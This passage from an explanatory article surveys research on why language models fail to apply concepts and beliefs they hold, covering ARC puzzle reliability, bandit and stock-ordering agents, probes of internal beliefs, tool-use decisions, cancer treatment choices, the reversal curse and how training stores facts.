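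Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, because models may have seen the public ones in training. On these, no model passed all five tests more than 8 per cent of the time. They kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it found the right grid, but those colleagues did not take the five tests. Most of the models also ran with low reasoning effort. Newer models therefore still show the pattern that Mancoridis and colleagues described, but on ARC puzzles, whose rules first appear in the prompt, rather than on concepts the models had learnt in training, such as haikus and sunk costs.

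### Uneven mastery

A model that usually applies a rule correctly may still be unreliable. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models apply rules, using 1,600 new grid puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each puzzle gives three examples of a rule, which the model must then apply to ten new grids. The study tested eight language models whose weights anyone can download, so the results do not describe the strongest commercial systems.

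The best of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.48 per cent of the grids correctly. Each puzzle had ten grids, and the model solved at least one in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17 per cent. All three figures cover the same puzzles and are averages over three runs.

Suppose the model had the same 63.48 per cent chance of success on every grid, and that each error was independent of the others. It would then solve all ten grids in

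0.6348¹⁰ ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 per cent of the puzzles. It would also solve at least one grid in practically every puzzle, since the chance of failing all ten would be 0.3652¹⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. The real model solved every grid in 23 per cent of the puzzles and none in nearly 7 per cent. Its errors were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a grid in a given puzzle, the expected share of puzzles it solves completely is the average of *p*¹⁰. This average rises when *p* varies between puzzles, even if the average of *p* itself stays the same.

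In the remaining 70 per cent of the puzzles, the model solved some but not all of the grids, averaging about 5.8 correct answers out of ten ((6.348 − 2.317) ÷ 0.7004). It may have found part of the rule or a shortcut that worked on some grids, or it may have known the rule and made mistakes in applying it. The scores do not show which, because the model did not have to state the rule.

Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every puzzle by hand to make sure that the three examples were enough to identify the rule. They also found that all ten grids were solved by at least one model in 68.88 per cent of the puzzles. Faulty puzzles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. Some concepts were much harder than others. Qwen3.5-27B got 83 per cent of the grids right for puzzles about the centre of an object or grid, but only 33 per cent for puzzles about counting. The new puzzles show counts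 as coloured stripes laid over the grid, which may be unfamiliar to the models.

The earlier potemkin results show a similar unevenness. After defining a concept correctly, the models classified ten examples without a mistake about 19 per cent of the time. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 27.5 per cent, they would do so about 4 per cent of the time, although this comparison is rough because Mancoridis and colleagues left out models that did no better than chance. When they also required four correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, the figure rose to 40 per cent. Even someone who is right 95 per cent of the time would classify all ten examples correctly on only 60 per cent of attempts. A correct definition with a few correct uses is better evidence that a model can apply a concept than a definition alone, but it does not show that the model will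 do so reliably.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. In the early stages of Qwen3.5-27B's processing, how similar two puzzles' representations were depended mainly on the layout of the grids. In the later stages, the representations tended to be similar if both puzzles required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and sharing one of the 16 concepts made less difference. This is a little like the difference between Chi and colleagues' undergraduates, who sorted physics problems by the objects in them, and the doctoral students, who looked for what would solve them. But Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on these representations when it answers.

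Some inconsistent use may come from having seen too few examples to learn the whole rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller neural network from scratch on the three examples in each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids in only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so in 58.3 per cent, well ahead of every language model they tested. This is not a direct comparison, because the small network learnt by changing its weights, while the language models only read three examples in the prompt.

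## Do agents act on what they correctly believe?

When a model gets six grids out of ten right, the score does not show whether it misunderstood the rule or knew it and made mistakes. This is easier to tell with agents, because many of them write down what they believe before they act, so the belief and the action can be checked separately. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between what an agent correctly states or represents and what it then does.

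The gap appears after the agent has noticed that a concept applies. For example, the manager of the wholesale firm might tell the meeting that the £400,000 was a sunk cost, and then vote to finish the system because the firm had already spent so much.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

One of the clearest examples comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google's Gemma 2 models on the multi-armed bandit, a gambling game named after slot machines. The player faces a row of buttons. Each pays random rewards around its own average, which the player does not know. The player has 50 presses to divide between trying new buttons and pressing the best one found so far.

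A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each button a score and always presses the one with the highest. In a common version, the score of a button that the player has pressed *n* times out of *t* presses so far is

(average reward from that button) + √(2 ln *t* / *n*).

The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. Suppose that after 20 presses in total, one button has averaged 0.5 over 12 presses and another has averaged 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.2 and 2.0, so the algorithm presses the second button, although its average is lower. It presses any untried button first.

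Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma 2 model (27 billion weights) to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 presses. Its calculations gave the right button 87 per cent of the time. After most of these correct calculations, however, the model pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, which the researchers call the greedy choice, instead of the one with the highest score overall.

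It is unclear exactly how often the model made the greedy choice after a correct calculation. The researchers give 64 per cent in their introduction but 58 per cent in their results, where the model chose the best button only 21 per cent of the time. The 58 and 21 per cent may be shares of all decisions, since they appear in a row that adds up to 87 per cent. If so, the model made the greedy choice after 67 per cent of its correct calculations (58 ÷ 87).

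To act on what it knew, the model only had to name the right button, which it had already found by writing out the method and carrying it out. Its mistakes also followed a clear pattern. In ordinary play with ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-weight models tried about 6.5 of them on average and rarely tried a new one after the tenth press. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, tried four. When one action filled its record of the game, this smallest model usually repeated that action even if the rewards were low. This resembles Anderson's account of skill, in which a person can follow a strong habit instead of a more suitable rule that they have rarely used.

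Schmied and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the two smaller models, using the buttons' payouts as the reward. Both models came closer to the best possible total. The share of buttons the smallest model tried also rose by 12 per cent, despite falling early in training. A bonus for pressing an untried button raised this share more, from 50 to 70 per cent. In noughts and crosses, training raised the smallest model's average score against a randomly moving opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game.

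The researchers conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. The 87 per cent figure comes from the largest model, but they trained the two smaller ones, and the improvements they report are in exploration and reward. Even after training, the models explored less than they should have.

Making the agent try every button once at the start was simpler than training and helped more. With this change, the largest model nearly matched the UCB algorithm. It could therefore choose well among buttons it had tried, but it was poor at trying new ones, even when it had calculated that it should.

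These results may not carry over to stronger models, because Gemma 2 is small and dates from 2024. The training experiments also limited each answer to 256 tokens (words or fragments of words). Doubling that limit made the trained 2-billion-weight model perform as well as the trained 9-billion-weight one, so some of the weakness came from having too little room to reason. The limit does not explain the gap between belief and action, because the researchers allowed 2,048 tokens per press when they measured that gap.

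### Twenty-six weeks of stock orders

In a bandit game, a researcher can calculate the best move at each press and see whether the agent made it. This is harder in most jobs, where a poor result might come from misreading the situation or from responding badly to it. Deb and Krishnan (2026) tried to separate these causes in *STOCKTAKE*, using a simulated job similar to the wholesale manager's. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to minimize the total cost.

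This cost depends on six factors that the agent cannot observe directly: customer demand, the reliability of its cheapest supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, the quality of the goods and the state of the Suez Canal. Each factor moves at random between normal conditions and periods of stress. The agent sees a weekly report of symptoms, such as how many days ships are waiting for a berth. Most of these symptoms are noisy and some are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure.

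Each week the agent decides how much to order, from which supplier and by which route. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week. Each unit of demand that the firm cannot meet costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. The agent has to explain each decision in writing, and a separate language model then lists the current problems mentioned in the explanation.

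Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two automatic policies that face exactly the same events. One is the symptom-blind floor, which never looks at the symptoms. It orders enough each week to bring the total stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed target:

target = *μL* + *zσ*√*L*.

Here *μ* is the average weekly demand (20 units), *L* is the number of weeks an order must cover (4), *σ* measures how much demand varies from week to week (4 units), and *z* sets the safety margin (1.67). The target is therefore 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × 2, or about 93 units.

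The other is a reference policy based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each week it updates its probabilities for the state of each hidden factor and simulates about 200 possible futures. It then tests a short list of actions in all of these futures and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. It receives the same report as the agent and has no direct access to the hidden factors. Its simulations involve chance, so the researchers average its cost over 20 runs.

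They calculate an agent's skill as

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (floor's cost − reference's cost).

An agent with a skill of 0 does no better than the rule that ignores the symptoms, and one with a skill of 1 matches the reference policy. In one scenario, the floor cost $9,101 and the reference $6,932, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was

(9101 − 8539) ÷ (9101 − 6932) = 0.26,

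so it gained about a quarter of what the reference policy gained by reading the symptoms.

Four models each played 50 scenarios.

| Model | Disruptions detected | Average skill | Median skill | Scenarios cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

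All four agents noticed disruptions about equally well, usually in the week the disruptions began. The two with the lowest average skill noticed them slightly sooner than the others, but on average those two would have done better by following a fixed rule and ignoring everything they had noticed. DeepSeek beat the fixed rule in most scenarios, but a few very expensive ones pulled its average down.

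Claude Sonnet 5 under-reacted in the scenario where its skill was 0.26. It recognised in week 16 that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. The congestion lasted until week 24, and demand rose in the meantime. By week 22 the firm had been out of stock for two weeks, but the model noted that 104 units were in transit and wrote that ordering more "would only add to an already oversized pipeline". Many of those units were stuck in the congestion it had identified. The firm went four weeks in a row without stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 per week. The reference policy had kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

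DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure but over-reacted to it. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra stock and ordered another 80 units by sea. Together with the 117 units already in transit, the sea order came to almost ten weeks of normal demand. The canal reopened after two weeks, but the firm still had to pay the fees and the cost of the surplus stock. The model's skill in this scenario was −1.45.

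The same model can make both kinds of mistake. In the nine scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5's costs exceeded the floor, it spent more on air freight alone than the whole excess. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly overspending on real problems. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. It mentioned soaring freight prices and defective goods in its explanations, but in 87 per cent of the scenarios with a price spike it never locked in its freight rate, and in 63 per cent of those with serious quality problems it never ordered an inspection.

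Deb and Krishnan also report that in weeks when the model had correctly named a current problem, the firm ran out of stock 24 to 34 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and 34 to 43 per cent of the time in scenarios with long port congestion. These rates do not measure how often the models failed to act. Every model had shortages more often when it had recognised a problem than when it had missed one (34 against 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And a model can avoid shortages by overspending, which may be why the two models with the lowest skill had no more shortages than the others.

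The skill scores also have a weakness, because each model played each scenario only once and its score in any single scenario may depend a good deal on chance. Averages over about 50 scenarios are much more reliable, and the difference of 0.85 between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss as chance.

The bigger problem is that the reference policy uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the models receive only a description in words. For example, the policy uses the 85 per cent chance that congestion will last from one week to the next, up to a limit. The models' instructions describe how congestion affects deliveries, but not how long it tends to last. Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference but still treat the shortfall in skill as a failure to act on correct beliefs, when some of it could come from missing information about how the simulated world behaves.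 Missing information cannot easily explain why the models differ so much from one another, though, since they all had the same instructions.

Naming a disruption is also weak evidence that an agent's beliefs are correct. Claude Sonnet 5 knew that the port was congested but wrongly believed that the goods in transit would be enough. Given that belief, its decision not to order was sensible. It failed to work out what the congestion meant for deliveries and demand. This is closer to failing to meet the fifth demand, combining a concept with everything else that matters, than to knowing what to do and not doing it.

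### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Written explanations show only the beliefs that a model puts into words, so some researchers use probes to look inside the model. A probe is a simple statistical formula fitted to predict a fact, such as an opponent's hidden card, from the numbers inside a language model as it processes a prompt. If the predictions are accurate on new examples, the numbers contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

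*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B while the models played games with hidden information. The games were a repeated game with two possible actions, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player tries to hide that they do not know a secret word. In four of five comparisons, the probes estimated the hidden information more accurately than the models did when asked directly.

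In the two-action game, both players choose A or B, and the payoff depends on the two choices together. The opponent chooses each action with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. If *b*(*y*) is the believed probability that the opponent will choose *y*, and *u*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from answering *y* with *x*, the best choice is the *x* with the highest value of

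*b*(A) × *u*(*x*, A) + *b*(B) × *u*(*x*, B).

Suppose a player who chooses A scores 6 if the opponent chooses A and 2 if the opponent chooses B, while a player who chooses B scores 3 and 7 respectively. A player who thinks the opponent has a 70 per cent chance of choosing A can expect 4.8 from A and 4.2 from B, so should choose A.

Sobotka and colleagues found that in about 95 per cent of games, the model would have scored higher if it had made this calculation using the belief decoded by the probe. Llama 3.1 70B's own play closed only 34 per cent of the gap between random and perfect play. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

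The 95 per cent figure makes the models look worse than they were, because the researchers calculated each model's payoff from the probabilities it gave to the two actions. A model that gave the better action a 90 per cent chance would still fall short. But their conclusion was the same when they counted only the action to which the model gave the higher probability.

The set-up was unfavourable to the models in other ways. The prompt warned that players might adapt their strategies, which gave the models some reason not to trust their opponents' past behaviour, but the opponents never adapted. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing any reasoning.

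The decoded belief may not have been very sophisticated either. A similar formula fitted directly to the visible record of the game predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe might have been reading little more than a count of past moves. But even with just a count, the models could have played better, and they also played worse than the beliefs they stated in words would have allowed.

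Some of the lost payoff came from a bias towards the letter A rather than from strategy. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 90 per cent, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was better. Changing the labels showed that they favoured the letter itself, not whichever action came first in the prompt. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs across the three games.

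To find out whether the decoded beliefs influence decisions, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the numbers inside the models in the direction that the probe associated with a particular belief. They then checked whether the model's choices became more like those it made when the belief was true. In the two-action game this happened in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

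These weak effects may mean that the models hold an accurate belief but use it poorly, or that the probe found only part of a more complicated representation that guides their choices. Sobotka and colleagues argue that either way, accurate information was available to the models but did not fully inform their decisions. This is good reason to think the models could play better without learning anything new about their opponents. It is weaker evidence that they knew what to do and did something else, because the belief that guided them may have been less accurate than the one the probe found.

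The models' beliefs also became less accurate when the models had to combine several inferences, and as a game went on, the models revised their beliefs less consistently in response to new evidence. But the gap between belief and action may be smaller in stronger models. In GPT-5.4 mini, whose internals the researchers could not examine, the gap largely disappeared with two actions but returned with three.

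### Knowing when to use a calculator

An agent's beliefs about its own abilities matter too, for instance when it decides whether to do a sum itself or use a calculator. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied this decision in four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. They asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model and question if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then let the models use a calculator on 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine on 817 factual questions.

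The models' decisions about using a tool did not match their need for it in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions. Some of these mismatches are more serious than others. The 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 used the calculator unnecessarily on 38 per cent of the arithmetic problems, which is often a sensible precaution. The smallest Llama model needed the calculator but did not use it on 39 per cent of them, which is a weakness.

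The standard was also strict. A model with a 95 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Answering such a question directly would often be reasonable, but the study could count it as an error.

Cheng and colleagues fitted one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would use one. Both often worked, although the first was noticeably weaker on factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of how hard they are. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. Just before the model began to answer, the two directions were almost at right angles, so the signal for needing a tool was a poor guide to the signal for using one. In most of the mismatches between need and use that they traced, the first probe's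 prediction was correct, but the model then acted against it.

They also made two of the models follow the first probe. The software forced the model to use a tool whenever the probe indicated that one was necessary, and prevented it from using one otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's mismatches from 42 to 9 per cent. The smallest improvement was for the same model on factual questions, from 30 to 20 per cent. The relative reductions ranged from 35 to 77 per cent.

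The information was clearly useful, but the models may not have recognised that they needed help. The researchers fitted the probe using correct labels for when each model needed a tool, and the models never had those labels. In arithmetic, a probe could do well by detecting how long and complicated a sum is. The model certainly represents this in some form, but it may never have connected it with its own chance of making a mistake. In that case, the experiment would treat something the probe learned from the labels as the model's own knowledge.

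### A smaller gap in cancer treatment

The gap looks much smaller in medical decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, 1,586 from clinical guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. Software found that the model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final answer was incorrect on 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items, depending on the model.

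These percentages are not comparable with the results of Schmied and colleagues, who measured how often a model acted wrongly after reasoning correctly. The cancer study counts failures as a share of all items, including those where the model's reasoning never mentioned the right step. We can convert the figures roughly if we assume that the reasoning behind every correct answer mentioned the right step. Qwen 3.6-Plus, which had the largest gap, answered about 31 per cent of the items correctly. Of the items where its reasoning mentioned the right step, it would then have failed to act on that reasoning in 9.1 ÷ (9.1 + 31), or about 23 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the smallest gap, the figure would be about 16 per cent. On this estimate, the gap is no longer tiny, but it is still smaller than in the bandit game.

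Mentioning the right step is also weak evidence of knowing what to do. In one common pattern, a guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed all of them, including the right one for the patient, and then asked for more information. Such a response doesn't show that the model had identified the best treatment.

The most cautious models tended to have the largest gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to an answer more readily, though often to a wrong one. It also had the lowest score on the guideline questions. Gemini and GPT-5.5 acted prematurely or without essential information on about 21 per cent of those questions, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the other seven models. Making a model more decisive can therefore shrink the gap without improving its decisions.

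The models had more trouble finding the part of a guideline that applied to the patient than choosing between the options within it. For 77 per cent of the questions that required moving the patient to a different section of the same guideline, none of the nine models gave a fully correct answer. The same was true of 65 per cent of the questions that required choosing the right pathway at the outset, but only 22 per cent of those that required choosing between treatments at a given point in a guideline.

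### Why the size of the gap varies

The gap depends partly on how much work remains after the agent has formed a correct belief, because turning a diagnosis into a plan leaves more room for error than carrying out a plan. In the cancer study, the model had already mentioned the next step in its reasoning and only had to commit to it. In STOCKTAKE, an agent that knew the port was congested still had to decide how much to order, when and by what route, while demand and prices were changing.

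Habits can also affect which action a model takes. The largest Gemma 2 model had almost nothing left to do after its calculation, but it usually pressed a familiar button. The models in the two-action game similarly favoured the letter A. These mistakes do look like failures to act on a correct belief, but they come from older or smaller models, or from experiments that allowed no written reasoning.

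None of these researchers compared the models with people on the same tasks. A human stock manager who spots congestion at a port may also order too much or too little, and the skill formula in STOCKTAKE could measure that just as well.

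## Why can a model learn something in training and fail to use it later?

In the bandit game and the stock-ordering job, the agents had most of what they needed in the prompt or in their own reasoning. A concept learnt in training is harder to retrieve because it exists only as a pattern in the weights. The model may be able to retrieve it when asked one question but not another.

### From a sentence to the weights

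Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", about an invented composer. The model reads it from left to right, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁),

where *w*ₜ is the word at position *t* and the sum covers the whole text. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The adjustments therefore make "*Abyssal Melodies*" more likely after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of". They do nothing to reward the model for producing the name after "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", unless that wording also appears somewhere in the text.

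In probability theory, each direction can be calculated from the other with Bayes' rule:

P(name | work) = P(work | name) × P(name) ÷ P(work).

A model's weights compute how a text continues from its beginning, so training on this sentence mainly changes how the model continues a text that mentions Uriah Hawthorne. The model can't search its weights like a table, where it could look up the fact from either end.

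In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on a fact in one order learns little about it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. In some facts the name always came before the description, and in others it always came after. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

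When a question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of the descriptions and the right description for 50.0 per cent of the names. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the order, the model scored 0.1 per cent or less, and it did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random one. Yet models can easily answer the reversed question when the original sentence is in the prompt.

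Another of their experiments tested something closer to using a rule. Llama models learnt 1,100 instructions for answering particular questions and saw examples of 1,000 of them being followed. The models followed more than 80 per cent of the other 100 when the instructions put the question before the answer, but less than 7 per cent when the answer came first, as in "Answer with this when you see that". In Anderson's terms, the models could rarely use a rule if its THEN part came before its IF part in the training text.

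Word order could matter for concepts too. A textbook usually names the sunk cost fallacy and then describes it, but the manager in the meeting has to get from a remark about £400,000 to the concept. The sunk cost fallacy is well known, so the training text also contains many stories followed by the name of the fallacy, but a rare concept may appear only in a definition.

The evidence about facts that models learnt in ordinary training is more tentative. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the names of those parents and asked for the child, it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on. The researchers also did not test people, most of whom would probably find it easier to recall a film star's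 mother from the star's name than the reverse.

Changing what the model has to predict can change the result, which supports the explanation based on word order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task, compared with 0 per cent for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

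Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers argue that adding more text would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will still appear in only one direction.

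### Learning the biography but not the person

A model can fail to answer even when the question follows the direction in which it learnt the fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including the person's date of birth, university and employer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked the same questions about the other half.

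The models had read everybody's biography, so they only had to retrieve what they had learnt. How well they did depended on how much the biographies varied.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about people outside the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| One wording, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
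| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

In the first case, the model had memorised the biographies. It predicted the first word of each fact correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. But when it predicted Anya Briar Forger's employer, it had just read her date of birth, home town, university and subject. Together, these details identified her as well as her name did, so the model could predict the employer without connecting it to her name. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" gave only her name.

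Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to check this explanation. In models trained on one fixed biography of each person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time before the other facts had appeared, but almost always just before the employer's name. In models trained on five varied biographies of each person, the probes were nearly perfect from the start. Varied text had tied each fact to the person, because the person's name was the only clue that appeared in every version.

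More repetition did not have the same effect. A larger model with 682 million weights still failed after reading the same biographies 1,350 times. Fine-tuning afterwards did not fix this, because it could teach the model how to answer questions but could not easily reorganise how the weights stored 100,000 biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend rewriting important texts in several ways before pretraining. Including questions from the start also helps. Models that saw biographies and questions together correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about people who appeared only in the biographies, even when each person had just one fixed biography. Training on many versions of the biographies of some people, the "celebrities", also helped the model answer more questions about people with only one biography.

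This resembles the finding that people solve more problems after reading two stories that differ on the surface. But a person might remember Anya's employer after reading about it once, without needing five versions.

These models were tiny by current standards and learnt from very uniform text, whereas the internet describes well-known people and ideas in many ways. But *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do. It also treats varied text as crucial for learning facts instead of only memorising sentences. Larger models should therefore struggle most with facts and concepts they have seen in only a few forms.

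### Comparing and inverting facts

A model that can recall a fact may still be unable to use it. In a companion paper, *Knowledge Manipulation*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested models that could retrieve people's birth dates and university subjects almost perfectly. They asked the models whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, or which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject. They had given each of 100 subjects an arbitrary luck score, which the models had to learn from examples.

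The models answered questions with and without a hint. In this experiment, a hint meant that the model first wrote down the facts it needed. For the question about luck, it would write "Communications; Music" before giving its answer.

| Task and number of people in the training questions | Answered directly | Wrote the facts first |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd month, 10,000 people | 75.9% | 94.2% |
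| Even or odd month, 50,000 people | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Luckier subject, 50,000 people | 53.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on both tasks. The model's accuracy at comparing subjects directly stayed close to that level even with 2.5 million training examples. Including written facts in some of the training examples raised its accuracy to only 55.0 per cent when it later had to answer without them.

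To compare two people's subjects directly, the model has to retrieve both subjects, convert them into luck scores and compare the scores before it produces the first word of the answer. Writing the subjects down puts them in the text, where the model can use them like any other information in the prompt. The remaining errors then come mostly from failed retrieval. If the model retrieves the month correctly with probability *h* and otherwise guesses, its expected accuracy is

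*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.5.

With 10,000 people, *h* was 0.91, which gives 95.5 per cent, close to the 94.2 per cent that Allen-Zhu and Li observed.

The researchers found similar problems in GPT-4. Without writing down the dates, it correctly compared the birth dates of 71.1 per cent of pairs of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3 per cent of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. The researchers think it had seen fewer examples about the older group. The comparisons may also have been harder because the dates were closer together.

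A chain of thought can largely solve this kind of problem, and reinforcement learning may teach models to write down the relevant facts without being asked. But the model must first know which facts to write, which is why searching in reverse, from facts to a name, is so much harder. Given a person's date of birth, university, employer and other details, the models almost never named the person. Varied biographies did not help as long as the name came first, and accuracy improved only when some of the facts appeared before the name in pretraining.

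Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 correctly produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 per cent. It could produce the previous verse of the Bible, however, by writing down the number of the given verse, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This worked because numbers appear both before and after verses in its training text, so Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents.

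The researchers propose using such tasks to tell people and models apart, but they did not give people the same training. Someone who knows a novel by heart may also struggle to recite it backwards. The researchers' examples from Chinese poems and idioms should be easier for people, since they chose ones that many Chinese school leavers are supposed to know in both directions.

### The same facts in the prompt

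A model could fail to reverse a fact because it reasons poorly or because of the way training stores the fact. To separate these explanations, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt.

On the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiment, the model was almost perfect when the documents were in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning on them. Random guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names that had correctly completed some other training sentence. The reversal curse therefore persisted in a Google model released in 2024, well after GPT-3.

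The difference was smaller when each fact belonged to a richer body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the familiar words with nonsense ones so that the model could not use what it had already learnt. After fine-tuning, the model got more reversals right than it would have by chance. Related facts can help. If a model has read that birds include eagles, for example, also reading that eagles have wings gives it another way to connect eagles with birds.

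The model still did better with the documents in the prompt, especially on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts. But putting them there hardly helped when the only fact the model had about a category was which larger category it belonged to. So a model may not work out everything that follows from information, even when that information is in its prompt.

Concepts often involve a procedure as well as facts. A preliminary experiment compared how well a model learnt an invented mathematical operation from examples in its prompt and from fine-tuning. The operation resembles finding a derivative but follows different rules, such as turning *cx*ᵉ into (*c* + *e*)*x*ᵉ⁺². With only a few examples, the model usually learnt the operation better from the prompt. More examples improved fine-tuning but made little difference in the prompt.

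When fine-tuning used eight examples, training the model to identify the type of expression before solving it helped, as in "This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function". Putting the same remark after the answer did not help. The benefit may come from what the model writes while solving the problem, rather than from a deeper change in what it has learnt. The doctoral students in physics who looked for the relevant law before choosing a method had a similar advantage.

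Lampinen and colleagues propose improving a model's training data by using its ability to reason from its prompt. They asked a model to write out what followed from the training documents, including rephrasings, reversals and links between documents, and then fine-tuned on both the documents and these inferences. On many of the tests, this worked better than putting the original documents in the prompt. It takes more computation during training, but the model can then use the conclusions without needing the documents in its prompt.

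A smaller version of Gemini, however, sometimes did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The larger model was also less accurate with the celebrity documents in its prompt when they used nonsense names, so unfamiliar material is harder to use even when it is in the prompt. The study did not test newer models that write a long chain of thought. These models can recall a fact in its original direction and then reverse it in the text, if they first generate the right name.

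### Reciting a code without using it

A later study, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), describes a broader version of the problem. Its title comes from experiments on rats in mazes in the 1920s and later. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When they returned hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the right place. They had learnt something that had no use at the time and later used it for a new goal.

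The researchers argue that training a language model on one task rarely prepares it to use what it has stored in its weights for another task, even when the same document contains the answers to both. For example, a model might read a document and practise answering "Who did Plato teach?" If the document also contains the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", the model may be able to answer that question when the document is in its prompt, but usually not when the document is gone.

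The researchers' clearest test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which gave replacements for 40 symbols. They trained a model from scratch on definitions of the codebooks and examples of messages in code. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message the model had to encode.
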